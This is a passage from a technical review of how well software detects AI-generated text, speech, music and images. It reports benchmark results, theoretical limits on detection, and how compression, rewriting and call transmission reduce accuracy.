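Short texts contain fewer clues. In the audit by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero missed 5% of Claude Opus 4's Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words. It missed 12% of passages under 50 words, while Pangram missed 1.5%. Pangram's false positive rate was about 2% on short human reviews, compared with zero on novels and résumés. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the short passages. On short AI-written news items, Pangram missed 22% and GPTZero missed 44%, but these figures seem to be based on only nine items.

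Detection accuracy depends on genre, because some kinds of writing leave the author less freedom. Pangram 3.3 wrongly flags 0.49% of poems, by the company's count, compared with 0.02% of English academic writing. The company also warns of false positives on bullet lists, manuals, templates and dense equations. In mathematical proofs, the main problem is missed AI text. *SnapJudge* found that Pangram 4's own labels caught only 32% of AI-written proofs when the input was text extracted from a PDF. Recalibrating the threshold to a false positive rate of 0.1% raised this to 66%. Detection may be harder here because people and models use much the same stock phrases in proofs, and because PDF extraction can garble the formulas.

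Detectors are also weaker outside English. Visokay and colleagues tested several on texts that 2023-era models wrote in Chinese, German, Russian, Italian and other non-English languages. Pangram 4 detected 71% of the texts, the open Pangram model 36% and Binoculars 15%. Text from newer models might be easier or harder to detect. These figures also pool all the languages, so the rates for individual languages may differ widely.

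### Why rewriting is harder to detect

A model that writes from scratch chooses the examples, the order of the points and every word, so its habits can show in all of them. When it rewrites a person's draft, the names, facts, claims and much of the structure come from that person, so the model's habits show mainly in the wording. The person's details also keep the text less predictable, which makes it harder for a predictability-based detector to flag. A light polish leaves even fewer signs of the model. In the lightest edits that Desai and colleagues included from one benchmark, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words, or about 15 words in a 750-word document.

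Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, measured the effect on matched texts. They began with 1,800 human texts and had four small downloadable models do three things: write a new text on the same topic, rewrite the human text, and rewrite their own new text. With a false positive rate of 1%, the results were:

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| AI text from scratch | 91% | 94% |
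| AI text rewritten by the same model | 78% | 83% |
| Human text rewritten by a model | 31% | 15% |

Rewriting therefore explains only a small part of the drop. Perrone and Romano caution that the models changed the human texts more than their own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human content. But heavier rewriting adds more of the model's own wording, which should make the text easier to flag, so the human content is the more likely explanation.

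A classifier trained on edited text can do better. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of the texts that participants in the study by Dycke and colleagues wrote with AI help, while Binoculars flagged 34%. However, the AI had written 77% of the words in the median text, which is far more than light polishing. The strongest of the general-purpose models correctly labelled the prose in about 77% to 81% of cases where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the words.

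Whether a polished text should be flagged depends on the rule in force. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a model lightly edited research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38%. Under a rule that allows language help, all of those flags would be false accusations. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) argues that falsely accusing writers is worse than missing violators. It reports a 69% drop in Originality.ai's performance on human articles that GPT-4o had polished.

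In the reverse case, where a person retells a model's story in their own words, any detector that judges only prose will miss the AI's contribution. Pangram 4.1 classified 96% of such texts as human, which is correct for the prose. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could identify where the ideas came from. Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of these texts, but Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. Most detectors still won't catch a student who takes an essay's whole argument from a chatbot and writes it up alone.

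### Is there a limit to what detectors can do?

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) argued that detection must fail as models improve. They used total variation distance (TV) to describe how much the probability distributions of human and AI writing differ. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

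A detector in effect picks out a set of texts to flag. Its detection rate H and false positive rate F are the probabilities of that set under AI and human writing, so H can never exceed F by more than TV. H also cannot exceed 1. On a graph of H against F, even the best detector's curve must therefore stay at or below the line H = F + TV until it reaches 1. The area under the highest permitted curve gives the bound:

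AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, the limit is just under 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If models learn to write just as people do, TV approaches zero and no detector can do much better than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but argued that the total variation distance (TV) depends on how much text the detector receives. A detector that struggles to distinguish two sources from one sentence may do so easily with a hundred. They showed that TV approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows, unless the two distributions are identical. The number of samples needed for reliable detection rises roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample.

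For example, suppose a detector's scores for single passages follow normal curves with a d′ of 0.2. Averaging the scores of n independent passages multiplies d′ by √n, because the signal stays constant while the noise shrinks. The AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. One passage gives an AUROC of Φ(0.14), or about 0.56. A hundred passages give a d′ of 2 and an AUROC of about 0.92. The bound holds at both lengths, because TV rises from 0.08 to 0.68, which raises the limit on AUROC from about 0.58 to 0.95.

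The bound also gives an estimate of how different human and AI writing are. In the audit by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram's lowest AUROC in any genre was 0.998, on restaurant reviews of about 130 words. If that sample was representative, TV must have been at least 0.94. The models of 2025 therefore wrote reviews very differently from people, at least with an ordinary prompt, and the 2026 results give no sign that newer models are closer. Opus 5.5 also identified the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each company's models seem to have a recognisable style.

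Sadasivan and colleagues could answer that TV depends on how people use a model as well as how good it is. Imitating a particular scientist or polishing a human draft reduces TV, and detectors do worse on both kinds of text. The bound limits detection in those cases, though ordinary AI text is still detectable.

### When more text does not help

The example with a hundred passages assumed that each passage is separate evidence. In practice, passages by the same writer share a vocabulary, a subject and perhaps a template. If the scores of any two passages from the same source have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them gives

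d′ = 0.2 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

which can never exceed 0.2/√ρ. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit:

| Passages | AUROC if independent | AUROC if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | 0.67 |

Real detectors make correlated errors. Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model's false positives clustered on particular websites, probably because it was reacting to page templates, so twenty flagged pages from one such site may all result from the same error. Likewise, if a student's natural style resembles a chatbot's, five flags on that student's essays are much weaker evidence than five flags on essays by unrelated people. A teacher who multiplies the false-positive probabilities together will be far too confident that the student used AI.

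More text also helps less when only part of it is synthetic. If a model wrote only ten of the hundred passages, averaging all of them gives a d′ of 0.2 instead of 2, and an AUROC of 0.56, the same as for a single passage.

Running a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. On pre-2022 English pages, the open Pangram model and Binoculars both wrongly flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so a flag from both is much stronger evidence than a flag from either alone. Pangram 4 and the open Pangram model, which come from the same company, tended to miss the same AI texts, so if neither flags an essay, the second result adds little to the first.

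## How well does software detect synthetic speech and music?

Speech gives a detector much more to examine than text does. At a common recording quality, a five-second clip contains 80,000 measurements of the sound wave, and a generator has to produce all of them. The best speech detectors now have equal error rates below 2% on most standard tests, but many freely available ones do little better than guessing on recent synthetic voices. Phone and video calls also remove some of the evidence detectors depend on.

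### What speech detectors measure

Most speech generators end with a network called a vocoder, which turns a compact description of the sound into a waveform. That description is often a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) explains that the best current detectors essentially pick up small faults in the waveform. These faults can be inaudible. Software can therefore catch a voice that convinces listeners, but miss a crude one from a generator that wasn't in its training data.

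Early detectors used features that engineers designed by hand to describe natural speech. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) describes two later designs, RawNet2 and AASIST, that work on the raw waveform. RawNet2 begins with a bank of filters that each pass one band of frequencies. AASIST adds a network that relates patterns across frequencies and over time. Both learn to recognise synthetic speech from labelled examples.

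Newer detectors usually start from a large speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or its multilingual relative XLS-R. Developers train these models on huge amounts of unlabelled human speech, typically by hiding parts of a recording and having the model predict the missing parts. The model learns to represent natural speech in detail without any fakes, and a classifier then uses those representations to distinguish real speech from synthetic. AntiDeepfake, from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, trains such models further on a large collection of real and synthetic speech. *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* compared 20 speech models and found XLS-R and WavLM Large among the most accurate. Models of their type also coped better with noise, echo and compression.

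### From recording to score

*Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple detector. If someone submits a five-second voice message, a large speech model called w2v-BERT 2.0 divides it into short slices and describes each slice with 1,024 numbers that also reflect the surrounding speech.

The detector then condenses all the slices into one description of fixed length. For each of the 1,024 features, it calculates a weighted average and a weighted standard deviation:

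average = Σ wₜhₜ

spread = √(Σ wₜhₜ² − average²)

Here hₜ is the feature's value in slice t, and the weights wₜ add up to 1. If a feature is 0 in nine slices and 5 in a tenth, where the voice has a brief metallic glitch, equal weights give an average of 0.5 and a spread of 1.5. Giving half the weight to the tenth slice raises both to 2.5, so the glitch has more influence on the result. During training, the detector learns four ways of setting these weights.

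Finally, a small network turns the condensed description into a single number z, and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 3 gives 0.95.

The training data mattered more than this design. Trained on several merged public datasets, the detector had an equal error rate of 7.2% over 14 test sets combined. Balancing the sources and adding more real speech reduced the rate to 5.4%. Distorting training recordings with noise, music, echo, compression and dropouts then reduced it to 1.5%.

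### Familiar and unseen generators

ASVspoof is the main series of public challenges in detecting synthetic speech. The latest, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), used speech from many people in varied recording conditions. Contributors made the fakes and tested them on stand-in detectors. Entrants could train on fakes from eight text-to-speech systems (*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, 2025). The final evaluation used 16 other kinds of attack, including voice conversion and fakes altered to mislead detectors.

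The evaluation contains 680,774 clips, about a fifth of them real. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports equal error rates of 29.1% for the organisers' AASIST baseline and 2.6% for the best entry, which was allowed to use outside training data.

A detector's results on development data are a poor guide to its results in the final evaluation. In *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), one detector built on XLS-R had an equal error rate of 0.34% on the challenge's development set and 4.75% on the evaluation set. A version trained with additional distortions did worse on the development set (2.39%) but better on the evaluation set (4.22%). Compression may explain some of the higher error on the evaluation set, since those clips had also passed through various codecs (programs that compress and restore sound).

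*Speech DF Arena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that scores detectors on 14 test sets. Lin and colleagues reproduce the results, and the table shows equal error rates for four detectors on four of the sets. In-the-Wild contains real and fake clips of celebrities from the internet, and ADD 2022 contains noisy speech.

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | ADD 2022, track 1 |
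|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.8% | 35.5% | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| XLSR+SLS, built on XLS-R | 0.2% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 34.0% |
| Teffic-Audio | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| Modulate VELMA-2 (commercial) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 5.1% |

All four detectors do very well on ASVspoof 2019, so that test can no longer distinguish a good detector from one that fails on other tests. Teffic-Audio was trained partly on the official training data for ASVspoof 5 and ADD 2022. Its training data did not include In-the-Wild, so its 1.3% result there is better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar material. But In-the-Wild dates from 2022, and synthetic voices have changed a lot since then.

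*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight public detectors on speech from ten generators, most of them released in 2025. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, and most were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Seed-VC, a voice conversion program, was the hardest to detect, and no detector had an equal error rate below 41% on it.

A single detector's success rate can vary just as much from one generator to another. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, trained a very simple classifier on XLS-R's features and the 2019 fakes, then tested it on 84 newer English generators. It caught 89% of the clips on average, but the rate ranged from 39% for DeepGram to 100% for several others. It tended to miss clips from generators whose speech was closer, in XLS-R's features, to real recordings than to the fakes it had trained on. The newer set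 had no real speech, so the test could not measure a false positive rate.

King attributes the problem to training on known fakes. A detector can even learn a flaw in the dataset that has nothing to do with synthesis. In some earlier challenge data, for example, stretches of complete digital silence helped distinguish real clips from fake ones. One remedy is to model real speech and flag whatever deviates from it, though such systems still use some fakes for training or tuning.

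### Commercial detectors

Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* points out that speech-detection vendors all report accuracy of about 99%, each on its own test set. So Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, made a shared test of 4,524 English clips and kept the labels private. Half the clips are real, and the rest come from about 25 recent speech generators.

Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work at Neural Defend, report the October 2026 results for 28 systems in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Two of the company's models came first with three errors each. Thirteen systems were at least 95% accurate, up from two in May. Some well-known vendors did badly. Hive missed 30.5% of the synthetic clips, and Reality Defender wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real ones.

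Of the 11 downloadable detectors, nine were between 48% and 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. AntiDeepfake reached 70%. It flagged almost no real speech but missed 59% of the fakes, so a lower threshold might have helped. Only Pella Research's pellav2 did well, at 96%. Even two detectors trained on a recent dataset, ASVspoof 5, were only 57% and 48% accurate in the June update of Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*.

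The ranking is more informative than vendors' own figures, but it may overstate the leaders' accuracy. The real clips come from three public collections of mostly clear, read speech, which developers may well have used for training. False positives could therefore be more common on everyday recordings. Most vendors also ran their own software and sent Podonos the results. On less clean audio that circulated in 2024, the best of eight commercial detectors was 89% accurate.

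When Neural Defend tested its larger model on the full ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, the model missed 302 fakes and wrongly flagged 219 of 138,688 real clips, or 0.16%. If one call in a thousand were synthetic and the model were as accurate on calls, only about 39% of the calls it flagged would be synthetic.

### Compression, noise, short clips and other languages

Compression does little harm to detectors trained to handle it. Neural Defend's model had an equal error rate of 0.05% on uncompressed ASVspoof 5 clips, 0.13% after a codec used for older mobile calls, and 0.35% in the worst condition, which applied two codecs in a row. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), another detector's equal error rate varied more by generator (0.5% to 7.7%) than by codec (2.9% to 4.5%).

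Less robust detectors can fail on MP3 files. The equal error rate of the best detector in Sharma and Wang's test rose from 26.7% on the original clips to 48.4% when the fakes were heavily compressed MP3s. Adding white noise to the fakes lowered the rate to 17.4%, but Sharma and Wang added no noise to the real clips, so the detector may simply have separated noisy recordings from clean ones. They also compressed only the fakes, so the MP3 result does not show how many compressed real recordings the detector would wrongly flag.

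The noisy ADD 2022 set is a fairer test. It was the hardest of the 14 sets on the leaderboard for both Teffic-Audio and Modulate's detector. Lin and colleagues included background music among the distortions in their training data, but they measured only the combined benefit of the distortions, so the effect of music alone is unclear.

Some products reject very short clips. Reality Defender rejected 17% of the Podonos clips, including everything under 1.5 seconds, and Corsound AI rejected 14%. When Podonos rescored the other systems on only the clips that these vendors had accepted, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +4.2 percentage points. Short clips therefore seem harder for some systems but not all.

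Studies disagree on how well detectors work across languages. Detectors trained on ASVspoof data had equal error rates from 8% to 93% on synthetic speech in various Indian languages. (A rate well above 50% means the detector tends to rate real speech as more suspicious than fake speech.) Eleven academic detectors scored between 40% and 50% on social-media clips in 14 languages, though those clips differ from laboratory speech in many other ways. But *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?*, from 2024, found that large speech models tuned only on English still performed well in other languages. Neural Defend's model had lower error rates in ten other languages than in English. Detectors may have less trouble with an unfamiliar language than with an unfamiliar generator or recording condition.

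Detectors also struggle when most of the recording is genuine. On clips in which a speech editor had changed a single word, a detector trained on older partial fakes had an equal error rate of about 24%. Neural Defend's model had a related weakness on SpeechFake, another large test set. Of its 665 misses, 635 were real recordings that a vocoder called BigVGAN had taken apart and rebuilt. These clips kept the human speaker, words and timing, so a detector could identify them as fake only from the waveform. Text detectors have similar difficulty with human drafts that a model has reworded.

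### Why live calls are so difficult

Phone and internet calls combine most of these difficulties. Older phone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so a detector can't pick up faults outside that range. In an internet call, software suppresses noise and echo, a codec compresses what remains, and the network loses some packets. The receiving app then adjusts the volume and may fill in missing frequencies. Each app does this differently, and app makers rarely publish the details.

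In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and synthetic speech through seven apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, to measure how transmission affects detection. A detector trained on the original files had an equal error rate of 5.4% on similar files. After transmission, the rate averaged 13.8% and ranged from 6.8% to 20.4% depending on the app. Training on matched pairs of original and transmitted recordings reduced the average to 6.8%.

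Detectors trained on eight older public datasets did far worse, with rates of 34% to 50% overall. Their rates were already 30% to 51% on the original files, so transmission was not their main problem. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* also found that training on realistic data, in this case speech that had passed through telephone networks, raised accuracy by 57% on a real-world benchmark and made more difference than using a larger model.

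If a scammer plays a cloned voice from a laptop into a phone, the loudspeaker and the room also alter the sound. On EchoFake, a test set of replayed and re-recorded speech, detectors without special training had equal error rates of 38% to 56%.

Several commercial systems report that they can score a clip in under a tenth of a second, so speed is not much of an obstacle. False alarms are a harder problem, because a detector monitoring a call has to make many decisions. If it checks a ten-minute call in five-second pieces and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine pieces (Hiya's false positive rate on the Podonos clips), a genuine call would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster on particular voices and lines, so most callers would have fewer problems and a few would be flagged constantly. Combining the scores over a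 longer stretch reduces false alarms but delays the warning.

Podonos has released two versions of its clips that imitate phone calls, one for older lines and one for 4G and 5G. It had published no results on them by its October release. The ranking therefore shows only how well vendors' detectors handle clear clips, and their order and error rates may differ on phone calls.

### Synthetic speech or the wrong speaker?

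A bank that identifies customers by voice needs to know whether the caller is the account holder. This is a different task from deciding whether the speech is synthetic. Speaker verification software condenses a voice into a list of numbers and compares it with a list stored when the customer enrolled. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = a·b / (|a||b|)

where a and b are the two lists. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The software accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

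Voice clones get past speaker verification because cloning models reproduce the traits it compares. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a verification system that wrongly accepted only 0.01% of human speakers, but clones made with three systems often passed. The clones scored above 0.55 on average for similarity to the target speaker, while two real recordings of the same person typically score 0.6 to 0.8.

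Adding a detector closes much of this gap, and ASVspoof 5 has a separate track for systems that combine the two checks. Some callers would still get the wrong result even if both checks worked perfectly:

| Caller | Synthetic speech? | Account holder's voice? | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | no | yes | accept |
| Another person speaking normally | no | no | reject |
| Thief using a clone | yes | yes | reject |
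| Thief playing a genuine recording | no | yes | reject |
| Account holder using a clone of their own voice | yes | yes | accept |

The last row could occur, since King describes early voice cloning as a way to give people with motor neurone disease a synthetic voice. The two checks cannot distinguish such a customer from a thief with a clone, or the account holder from a thief with a recording. The bank needs other evidence, which it could get by asking a question that a thief could not answer with a recording or by calling back on a known number.

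### Generated music

The error rates for speech cannot be applied to music. The speech tests above contain no songs, and the large speech models have learned the patterns of natural speech, not of drums or guitars. Songs can also be partly synthetic in more ways than a voice message. A song may combine a cloned voice with a real band, or a real singer with a generated backing track, and a detector that gives one score for the whole song cannot distinguish between these cases.

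Researchers have started to develop detectors that handle all kinds of audio. *Beyond Speech* (2026) combines features from two audio domains in a single detector, and a 2026 challenge called AT-ADD covers every type of synthetic audio.

Music detection should be easier than call screening in some respects, because a streaming service receives whole tracks that last for minutes and has time to analyse each one. But music goes through mixing, equalisation, compression and sometimes changes of speed or pitch, any of which could hide a generator's traces or produce similar ones. A music detector that does well on clean files from familiar generators could therefore fail as AASIST did after ASVspoof 2019.

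## How well does software detect AI-generated images?

The best detectors correctly classify nearly 90% of images from generators they were trained on, but most published detectors do little better than guessing on images from newer generators. In a 2026 test with AI images that had circulated online, the most accurate system detected 60% of them. Small edits to real photographs are even harder to detect than fully generated images.

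### What image detectors measure

Many generators build a picture in a small, compressed form and enlarge it at the end. Enlarging it computes neighbouring pixels from the same few values, so they are more regular than the pixels of a photograph. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a detector called NPR that uses this regularity. It shrinks the image, enlarges it again by copying pixels, and subtracts the result from the original. If a two-by-two block has brightness values of 100, 104, 97 and 110, NPR keeps the 100, copies it to all four pixels, and records differences of 0, 4, −3 and 10. A neural network then learns which patterns of differences are typical of generated images.

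Enlarging can also leave a faint grid across the whole picture. People can't see it, but a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, shows it as unusual strength at certain frequencies. The detector MAFDNet, which Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AIGI-26*, uses both kinds of evidence. Its frequency part computes

M = log(1 + |F|)

where |F| is the strength of each wave, and the logarithm stops a few strong waves from hiding the weak ones. It then averages M over 16 bands, from coarse to fine detail, and in four directions. With only this part and a similar measure of how the waves line up, the detector was 71% accurate. With only the pixel differences it was 81% accurate, and with both it reached 88.5%.

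AEROBLADE needs no training on fakes. It uses the autoencoder from a generator such as Stable Diffusion to compress and restore an image, then measures how different the restored image looks. An image that came out of a similar autoencoder should change little, while a photograph should lose more detail. The results depend heavily on how the difference is measured. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested the method on 1,500 images, with fakes from older generators, and reported an AUROC of 0.74 with one network comparing the images and 0.83 with another.

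UnivFD, from 2023, uses CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and UnivFD trains only a linear classifier on them. Because CLIP was not trained on labelled fakes, these numbers should be less tied to one generator's flaws. Among UnivFD's successors, FatFormer adds frequency information and C2P-CLIP adapts CLIP with learned prompts. AIDE combines filters for fine detail with a large network that recognises what the picture shows.

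General-purpose multimodal models can explain their verdicts and draw on knowledge of the world. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi K3 judged it fake, partly because the sign had survived the wildfire, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged it real because the light and terrain looked right. Such knowledge helps with pictures of public events but is unlikely to help with a fake receipt or a portrait of an unknown person.

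### Why new generators defeat old detectors

A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and newer generators may not leave the same ones. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested published detectors on seven newer generators. The table shows the share of fakes that three of the detectors caught.

| Generator | ForgeLens | PROBE | DINO-Det |
|---|---|---|---|
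| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.2% | 97% | 74% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.7% | 19% | 87% |
| FLUX.2 | 25% | 29% | 51% |
| Z-Image | 0.2% | 72% | 57% |
| Qwen-Image | 7% | 77% | 59% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0% | 42% | 29% |
| GPT Image 2 | 99% | 36% | 54% |
| *Real images wrongly flagged* | *0–1%* | *10–13%* | *5–6%* |

ForgeLens detected 99% of the images from GPT Image 2 and none from Nano Banana 2. The test sets for these two commercial generators are small, but the gap is far too large to be chance. ForgeLens was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, so GPT Image 2's files probably share some trace with that model's, though Jiang and colleagues do not identify it. Two other detectors, SAFE and LTD, detected 78% and 69% of the GPT Image 2 images but about 5% or less from any other generator. PROBE did worse on GPT Image 2 than on Nano Banana 2, so neither generator is harder for every detector.

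General features do not solve the problem by themselves. UnivFD caught at most 2.7% of the images from any of the seven generators.

Retraining can make detectors much more accurate. Training on images from Qwen-Image raised LTD's accuracy on the seven generators from 56% to 93%, and UnivFD's from 50% to 79%. Ding and colleagues found a similar improvement with 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. As released, 15 detectors were between 39% and 55% accurate, and AIDE detected one fake in a thousand. After training on 12,660 of the new images, AIDE was 87% accurate, just behind MAFDNet.

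The improvement did not carry over well to other collections. MAFDNet's accuracy fell to 70% on DailyBench and 68% on a third collection, although it still beat the 16 other retrained detectors on both. New generators explain only part of this drop, because MAFDNet had trained on images from at least three of the seven generators in DailyBench. It was 82% accurate on Qwen-Image-2512, which was not in its training data, although a later Qwen model was. Detectors probably also learn patterns that come from how a dataset's makers chose, cropped and saved its images.

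High scores on GenImage, a widely used benchmark with over a million images, can be misleading. Its newest generators date from 2022. Several detectors had a balanced accuracy of 91–96% on GenImage but only 52–79% on DailyBench's fully generated images. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real images accepted, so guessing gives 50%.) According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, later analysis found that differences in compression and resolution had distorted GenImage results. If the photographs in a test are JPEG files and the fakes are not, a detector can score well just by recognising JPEG compression. Newer benchmarks can have the same flaw. *TextRich* (2026), a test with text-heavy images from GPT Image 2, stores all its fakes as PNG files and some of its real images as JPEGs.

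### Training on thousands of generators

Community Forensics built a dataset of images from thousands of generators to try to make detectors less dependent on any one of them. It found that detectors generalise better when their training data includes more generators and a wider variety of them. Its own detector had a mean average precision of 0.987 out of 1 on the generators in its benchmark.

On the 100 difficult images of *VendorBench-100*, a published Community Forensics detector had an AUROC of 0.62. It caught 53% of the fakes and flagged 38% of the real photographs. Many of the fakes are face swaps, video stills or edited photographs, and 78 of the 100 images are at most 256 pixels on their longer side. Training on many generators may therefore do little to help a detector with other kinds of manipulation or very small files.

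Another approach is to keep retraining the detector. BitMind, the company behind *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, pays participants to produce new fakes and improve its detectors. It tested its November version and its April 2026 version on images from generators absent from the November version's training data, and AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90. BitMind was testing its own product, but the gain is plausible given how much retraining helped the academic detectors.

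### Commercial services and general-purpose models

*VendorBench-100* compares five commercial services, seven multimodal models and 24 open-source detectors on the same 79 fakes and 21 real photographs. The table shows the commercial services and the two best multimodal models.

| System | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 | 0.98 |
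| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 52% | 1 of 21 | 0.70 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 0 of 21 | 0.79 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 of 21 | 0.70 |

TruthScan and Hive usually gave fakes higher scores than real photographs, as their AUROCs show, but their default thresholds were too high for this set, so a customer who lowered them would catch more fakes. Reality Defender came second here, although it had wrongly flagged more than half of the real speech clips in the Podonos test, so a vendor's results in one medium are a poor predictor of its results in another.

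The false positive rates are very uncertain because they are based on only 21 real photographs. A service that wrongly flags 13% of real photographs would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 21. The fakes were also chosen to be difficult, so the detection rates do not show how well the services would detect ordinary AI images.

### Images that have deceived people

Chameleon is a test set of realistic AI images from online art communities, selected because people mistook them for photographs. At first, the best published method was about 65% accurate on it. By 2026, a detector called OmniAID had a balanced accuracy of 94% on Chameleon, and several others exceeded 90%.

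The same detectors did much worse on images from news events and online claims. Yu and colleagues searched news sites, fact-checks and social media posts for AI-generated or AI-edited images, and human reviewers checked the evidence for each one. The final set has 600 such images and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. On this set, OmniAID caught 31% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 6% of the photographs, for a balanced accuracy of 63%.

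General-purpose models did better than the ten specialised visual detectors. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the AI images with a false positive rate of 1.6%, and Kimi K3 caught 57% with a false positive rate of 3.1%. The best specialised detector, B-Free, caught 36%, also with a false positive rate of 3.1%. At Gemini's rates, 97% of flagged images would be AI-generated if half of all the images checked were, but only 28% would be if one in a hundred were.

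Different systems miss different images, so combining them can help. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 AI images that Gemini missed. Flagging an image when either system does would catch 73% of the AI images, with a false positive rate between 3.1% and 4.7%. But for 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the 24 systems tested labelled the image real.

These results could overstate how well general-purpose models perform. The images had all circulated publicly, often with a fact-check, so some models' training data may have included them or text about them. The collection also leaves out fakes that nobody has exposed, which may be harder to detect.

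### Compression, resizing and screenshots

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, where many detectors look for traces of AI generation. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measured how compression affects detectors, without retraining them, on images from 20 sets of fakes. The figures are balanced accuracy, and a lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

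| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 | Half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 75% | 71% | 65% | 71% |
| DRCT | 73% | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| DDA | 85% | 74% | 71% | 75% |
| GAPL | 91% | 82% | 75% | 93% |
| CuRe | 93% | 92% | 90% | 92% |

Compression need not ruin detection, since it barely affects CuRe, the paper's own detector. GAPL can handle resizing but not strong compression. Blur can be worse than either resizing or compression. MAFDNet's accuracy fell from 88% to 60% under moderate blur and to near chance under stronger blur.

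Compression does not always make detection worse. In the AEROBLADE test, heavy compression lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.78 with one comparison network but raised it from 0.74 to 0.76 with the other.

Face swaps are especially hard to detect in small images. When BitMind tested its detector on swapped faces, AUROC fell from 0.94 on the original images to 0.86 after JPEG compression and 0.80 after shrinking to 128 pixels. The AUROC of an older detector, SBI, fell from 0.86 to 0.36 on the shrunken images, so it tended to rate real faces as more suspicious than fake ones.

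Sharing an image online often combines several of these changes. For *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), researchers sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI images through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram two to six times each. They also photographed images shown on screens or projectors. The ten visual detectors that Yu and colleagues tested on these images had balanced accuracies from 51% to 91%. The comparison by Jia and colleagues showed that such averages can hide near-total failure on rephotographed fakes.

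Screenshots often include captions, buttons or other pictures around the image. Yu and colleagues compared 126 whole posts or collages with crops of the AI image in each. Cropping raised the visual detectors' average detection rate by 5 percentage points. AIDE improved most, from 12% to 35%, perhaps because the image had filled too little of the original file.

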